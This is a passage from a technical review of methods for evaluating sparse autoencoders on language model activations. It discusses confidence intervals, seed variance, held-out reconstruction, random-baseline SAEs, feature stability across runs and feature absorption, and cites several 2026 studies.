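SAE A has an FVU of 0.25 and SAE B has an FVU of 0.22, each with a standard error of about 0.06. Their intervals overlap almost completely, yet B is better on every document. Applying the standard error formula to the difference in error on each document gives B an advantage of 0.030, with a standard error of 0.004. To compare SAEs, researchers should score them on the same documents and calculate an interval for the difference, or resample the same documents for both.

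Adding documents narrows the confidence interval more than adding tokens from the same documents. A researcher with limited compute for the SAE can run the language model on many full-length passages and score only a few random positions in each. This preserves the context length and reduces the correlation between scored tokens.

### Variation between training runs

A confidence interval computed over held-out documents describes only the one trained SAE being scored. Showing that one training method is better than another requires several training runs of each, because results also vary with the random starting weights and the order of the data.

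This variation can be very small for reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports eight runs scored on about a million activations drawn after training. FVU ranged only from 0.1128 to 0.1131 at one layer and from 0.1543 to 0.1559 at the next. The content FVU of the standard Qwen SAEs discussed earlier varied more, by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. Three runs are enough to reveal a large problem but give only a rough estimate of the spread.

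David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured how noisy SAEBench scores are. One experiment repeated each interpretability test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

This threshold is 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. It is 0.083 for one version of targeted probe perturbation, which switches off latents to see whether they affect only the intended concept. That is almost as large as the average score of 0.094. Averaging several test runs helps, but the multipliers printed in the paper, 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, are too low. The paper's formula gives about 2.3 and 1.5.

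Reconstruction scores were not part of that experiment, but they did well in two others. In one, Chanin trained four very different SAEs and divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. In the other, he trained four similar SAEs with three seeds each and checked whether their ranking stayed the same across seeds. A rank agreement of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

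| Score | Spread divided by wobble | Rank agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 14.2 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 | 0.87 |
| Loss after splicing | 8.4 | 0.73 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 | −0.33 |

Variance explained can detect small differences that the interpretability scores can't. In the experiment with similar SAEs, almost none of the variation in this metric came from the training seed, and 61% came from differences between checkpoints, partly because the SAEs were still improving. Researchers should therefore compare SAEs at the same point in training. Both experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, so the noise could be larger in other layers or models.

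### Settings that must match

Several evaluation settings can change a score by more than a typical generalisation gap, so they need to be the same for every SAE and every kind of text in a comparison.

**Special tokens and padding.** Karvonen and colleagues leave out padding and the markers at the start and end of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them. Delisle and Tan leave out padding but keep the markers, so the two groups' scores cover different tokens even on the same text.

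Filters that remove tokens with extreme activations should use the same cutoff on training and test text, and papers should report the share of tokens removed from each. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) shows that FVU in vision models can depend heavily on which tokens are scored. For one CLIP model, FVU was 0.176 on all tokens and 0.042 on the outlier tokens alone. For a DINOv2 model, the figures were 0.115 and 0.001.

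Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens, but the reconstruction tests use passages of 128. An earlier section described an SAE whose variance explained fell by more than nine points between short and long passages, so a change in passage length can be mistaken for a change of domain.

Any normalisation constants used to centre or rescale the SAE's input should come from the training data. Sharma subtracts the training mean from the validation and test activations too. Karvonen and colleagues build their scaling constant into the SAE's weights after training, so nobody can recalculate it by accident.

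The baseline in the variance explained formula is a separate choice. It matters more on shifted text, where the training mean can be far from the test mean. If the squared distance between the two means equals 20% of the chat activations' variance, using the training mean instead of the test mean lowers an FVU of 0.30 to 0.25.

If a researcher uses BatchTopK's training rule during testing, L0 stays the same even on unfamiliar text. With a fixed threshold, L0 can change, as it did for the ReLU SAEs of Kissane and colleagues. Researchers should set the threshold on training data, use it unchanged on all test text, and report L0 for each test set.

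### A protocol for finding the cause of a low score

Memorisation, undertraining and shift can all produce the same disappointing score. The following procedure separates them for an SAE trained on web pages and meant for use on chat:

1. Group near-duplicate documents, then divide the web pages into a replay buffer, a larger pool for streaming, a validation set and a test set. Divide the chat data into training and test conversations.
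2. Train one SAE by replaying the buffer and another by streaming from the pool, with the same width, L0, number of presentations and learning-rate schedule.
3. Train a third SAE by streaming web pages for twice as long, and a fourth by streaming chat for the original length.
4. Repeat each run with at least three seeds.
5. Fix all thresholds and constants, then score every SAE on a sample of the buffer's documents, on the web test set and on the chat test set. Use equal passage lengths and calculate intervals by document.

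The streamed SAEs are a control because none of them train on the buffer's documents. Any difference between their scores on the buffer and on the test pages therefore comes from the text. The table gives invented results as the percentage of variance unexplained, so lower is better.

| SAE | Buffer pages | New web pages | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 26.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Streamed | 29.5 | 30.0 | 37.0 |
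| Streamed for twice as long | 27.5 | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Streamed on chat | 36.0 | 36.5 | 30.5 |

**Memorisation.** The replayed SAE's error is 26.0 on its buffer and 31.0 on new pages, a difference of 5 points. The streamed SAE's error on the same texts is 29.5 and 30.0, so the new pages are slightly harder and the replayed SAE's generalisation gap is about 4.5 points. Only 1 point of this gap comes from replay raising the error on new pages. The other 3.5 points come from a closer fit to the buffer, so a large gap doesn't mean that replay has done much damage.

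Streaming for twice as long lowers the error by 2 points on every text, so undertraining raises the error more than replay does here. But the longer run also uses twice as many unique activations. Doubling the number of passes over the buffer would show whether more training helps without new data.

Even with fresh activations, the widest SAE that Koriagin and colleagues trained scored much lower in the shortest run than at its best in the longest runs. Memorising a small buffer can't explain that difference.

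The streamed web SAE leaves 37.0% of the variance unexplained on chat, 7 points more than on new web pages. The SAE trained on chat leaves 30.5% unexplained on chat, so distribution shift accounts for 6.5 of those 7 points. The remaining half point suggests that chat is slightly harder to reconstruct.

Each of these differences supports a diagnosis only if it exceeds the uncertainty from both documents and training runs. Adding a run with an extremely small buffer can also test whether the procedure detects memorisation at all. Some of the SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* were trained on only 12,288 activations, with 32.8 million presentations in total, or about 2,700 passes. If a run like that shows no generalisation gap, the most likely explanation is that training documents have leaked into the test set.

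## Does a good held-out score show that the features are right?

A good held-out score does not show that an SAE has found the right features. In tests on artificial activations, where researchers know the true features, SAEs have explained about 70% of the variance while missing more than 90% of those features. On real models, SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can contain very different latents.

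### Why reconstruction looked like evidence

The argument for trusting reconstruction depends on sparsity. If an SAE can use only 20 latents per activation, directions that don't match the model's features should leave large errors, because a few wrong directions rarely add up to the right vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit premise of SAE evaluation. The premise fails for the infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent, but it could still hold in practice because real SAEs have limited width.

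A rough calculation shows how well random directions can reconstruct an activation. With 3,200 random directions and an activation of 100 entries, the best-fitting direction typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with the activation, so one latent captures 0.35², or about 12%, of its squared length. If each of 20 latents captured 12% of what the earlier ones left, together they would capture 1 − 0.88^20, or about 92%. Later latents capture a smaller share of the remainder than 12%, and an ordinary encoder doesn't find the best set, so a real score would be lower, but it could still be high with no true features in the dictionary.

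### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs in a space of this size. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. To help the SAEs, they matched the settings to the data, with a dictionary width of 3,200 and an L0 of 20. They then measured the cosine between each true feature and the nearest decoder direction.

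In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (described below) explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that using a fixed number of latents per activation makes it harder for training to settle on an alternative dictionary. The result is surprising because the true number of active features varied between activations, which BatchTopK allows and TopK does not.

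In the second version, feature frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The feature frequencies explain part of this. By our calculation, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% supply almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the dictionary with little effect on its score. The equal scores are more troubling, because the TopK SAE had found many more features than the others, yet its variance explained was no higher.

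### A less crowded test

Twenty active features are crowded in 100 dimensions, which may make them unusually hard to recover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15 in this test, compared with roughly 0.36 (our estimate) in the smaller one. The features in the larger test also depend on one another, as real ones probably do. Some tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when a general one such as "dog" is also active.

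The SAEs had 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are true features. They were trained on 200 million activations. The 2n/N estimate from an earlier section gives a generalisation gap of only 0.004% of the noise, so memorisation can't explain their errors.

The SAEs with the best features still reconstructed activations poorly, as measured by variance explained. These were Matryoshka SAEs, whose training also requires the first few latents to reconstruct each activation without the rest. They matched the true directions best and detected the true features most accurately.

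A matching pursuit SAE can improve its held-out score without finding more real features. It chooses latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. Because features overlap slightly, removing one leaves traces of its overlap with others, and the next latent can fit those traces instead of a real feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this as overfitting, but it differs from memorisation because the SAE repeats the search for every activation, which improves the score on new activations too.

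*SynthSAEBench* is a minimum test for SAE designs. Its activations are constructed as sums of sparse directions, which may be only partly true of a language model's activations, so a design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to do better on a language model. No design tested so far has recovered the benchmark's features perfectly.

### SAEs with random parts

With no list of true features for a real model, Korznikov and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding one component at or near random values:

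- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random directions that detect each latent, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned real features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. The causal editing test copies latent values from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

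| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored close to the trained SAE on automated interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that the tests therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

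Saying that the baselines match the fully trained SAEs overstates these results. The closest scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across three model layers and two designs, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 of them and at causal editing in 20.

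The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its minimum cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowers the reachable cosine to about 0.31. With this stricter minimum, variance explained fell to 69.1%, but causal editing fell only to 0.681 and sparse probing only to 0.637. These results still support the more modest conclusion that an SAE whose latents stay far from any particular feature can do fairly well on these tests.

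SAEs with frozen parts also scored almost as well as trained TopK SAEs on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues infer from this that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. But if the tests can't distinguish learned features from random ones, they can't show whether TopK recovered the real features.

Variance explained separated trained from frozen SAEs more reliably than the other scores did. A very low score is good reason to reject an SAE as an account of a layer. The frozen encoder leaves more than half the variance unexplained, so it would miss much of what the model represents in that layer even if each of its latents had a clear meaning.

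### Do better reconstructions help on other tests?

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that those with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on other measures. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures. Older ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, but with an L0 above 200 they were the best at sparse probing with one latent.

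Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also had mixed effects. It generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but it worsened feature absorption for every design, including slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider dictionaries split general features into narrow ones. A researcher who chose the width by reconstruction would therefore pick an SAE whose latents for general concepts more often fail to activate when those concepts are present.

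Some of these disagreements could be noise, since sparse probing in particular ranks similar SAEs differently from one training run to the next. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs is less likely to be noise, because designs of this kind led by 30–40% on absorption and on a test that switches off a few latents to stop a classifier using a misleading cue. The advantage on the classifier test did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the concepts less clearly.

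Frozen SAEs can also do well on the other tests, so good results there don't establish that the features are right. For the same reason, the finding by Koriagin and colleagues that replay preserves interpretability scores is weaker evidence about the directions themselves.

### How much data do reproducible features need?

Another approach is to train two SAEs and compare their latents. If a latent reflects something in the model, it should appear in both. Researchers usually count two latents as the same feature if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

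Ghosh and Mathai use a stricter rule. They pair the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if both methods give the same pair and both cosines exceed 0.7. The table compares SAEs trained on small streams of Gemma-2-2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations.

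| Design | Training activations | Both pairings agree | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5M | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25M | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50M | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5M | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25M | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50M | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction changed much less. On average, loss recovered for the BatchTopK SAEs was 0.007 below the reference with 5 million activations and 0.002 below it with 25 million.

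Loss recovered exaggerates the contrast between reconstruction and feature matching, because its scale compresses differences between good SAEs. For one BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, the score rose only from 0.984 with 5 million activations to 0.989 with 500 million, but the unrecovered loss fell by almost a third, from 1.6% to 1.1%. Reconstruction was still improving, though much less than the share of matching features, which rose from 1.1% to 18.2% for Qwen BatchTopK SAEs between 5 and 50 million activations.

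The experiment also leaves the cause of the improvement unclear. Ghosh and Mathai write that training used each selected activation once, and that the number of optimisation steps was the same for every amount of data. These statements conflict, because at their constant batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the runs with less data took fewer steps, the gains could come from longer training instead of more data. If all runs took the same number of steps, the 5-million run must have used each activation about 100 times.

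The SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and Mathai describe, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries (latent 2782 with latent 2782, for instance), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions in one SAE were still close to their starting points after 5% of training, when variance explained had already reached 80% of an eventual 86%. A shared start could account for much of the agreement between pairings at 5 million activations. One such pair matched a latent for the word "average" with a latent for mathematical formatting.

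### Training long after the error has settled

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measured how closely SAEs with different random starts agreed throughout training. The SAEs were trained on a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data). Agreement between TopK SAEs was no better than random early in training, but it kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached an average best-match cosine of 0.73, about 2.4 times what random dictionaries would give.

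The comparison with random dictionaries matters because each latent is matched to the most similar of thousands of candidates, which guarantees some similarity by chance. In this small model, chance gives a cosine of about 0.30. In a layer of Pythia-410M, which has more dimensions, SAEs of several widths reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training. An apparent effect of width on agreement then disappeared, which suggests that some earlier reports of unstable features were based on SAEs that had not finished training.

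Agreement between SAEs can also mislead. When Liu reset latents that had stopped firing, the average cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without resetting. A researcher who stopped at epoch 10 would have reported excellent reproducibility that came from the training procedure rather than from anything the SAEs had learned.

### What unstable features have in common

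Longer training does not remove all disagreement between SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same billion activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order but with different starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In runs of up to 10 billion activations, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

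These shares are higher than those of Ghosh and Mathai partly because the rule is looser, comparing only decoder directions and letting several latents share a match. The share also depends on which latents are counted. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the strict rule but calls a latent alive only if its own encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1, to filter out latents that have collapsed.

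The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them barely changed variance explained or next-token loss, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Two SAEs can therefore differ in many latents and still produce mostly the same reconstruction.

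Unstable latents also seem to be more than noise. Those from one SAE span nearly the same part of the activation space as those from another, although the individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but each of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of training runs. Many pairs of directions can describe the same plane, and each SAE had learned different ones.

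This explanation fits the GPT-2 results but isn't established for all of them. The unstable latents effectively span about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two random spaces that large would overlap a good deal. The overlap persisted when Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the leading directions, which is stronger evidence.

The training method had a large effect on stability:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
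|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Among the TopK SAEs, variance explained rose as stability fell, so choosing k for the best reconstruction would have picked the least reproducible features. The trade-off is not fixed, however. In the last two rows, JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. It was much more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed about as well, but they had to train several SAEs first.

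Stability can expose problems that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, while automated interpretability scores could still be high. But stable latents can be wrong. Two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder would match perfectly. ReLU SAEs are the most stable in the table, even though other designs score better on five of the eight measures in SAEBench.

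### Why more held-out data can't settle it

Testing an SAE on held-out activations shows whether its error is low beyond its training data, but if two dictionaries both have a low error there, the test can't show which one has the right features. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, notes that different dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity.

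Feature absorption gives a simple example. Suppose a model writes the direction (1, 0) for every word that starts with S and adds (0, 1) if the word is "snake". In a text where 10% of the S-words are "snake", two dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly:

| Word | Activation | Code with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other S-words | (1, 0) | First latent | First latent |
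| "snake" | (1, 1) | Both latents | Second latent |

The first dictionary contains the true features. In the second, the latent for S-words does not fire on "snake". Both have zero reconstruction error on the training text and on any amount of new text of the same kind. The second has a lower L0, 1.0 against 1.1, so a researcher who used both reconstruction error and L0 would choose the wrong dictionary.

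A larger test set only makes the estimate of each dictionary's expected error more precise, so if the two expected errors are equal, the estimates converge on the same number. Ghosh and Mathai prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same features, but the proof assumes that only one set of features minimises the expected loss. That assumption is false in the example, where the SAE is limited to two active latents and has no further penalty.

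Different data can sometimes distinguish the two dictionaries. If other text made the model produce (0, 1) alone, the first dictionary would still have no error, while the second's closest reconstruction would be (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. But a model that always represents "snake" as an S-word would never produce that activation. Only a test of the latents could then distinguish the dictionaries, such as checking whether the S-word latent fires on every word that starts with S.
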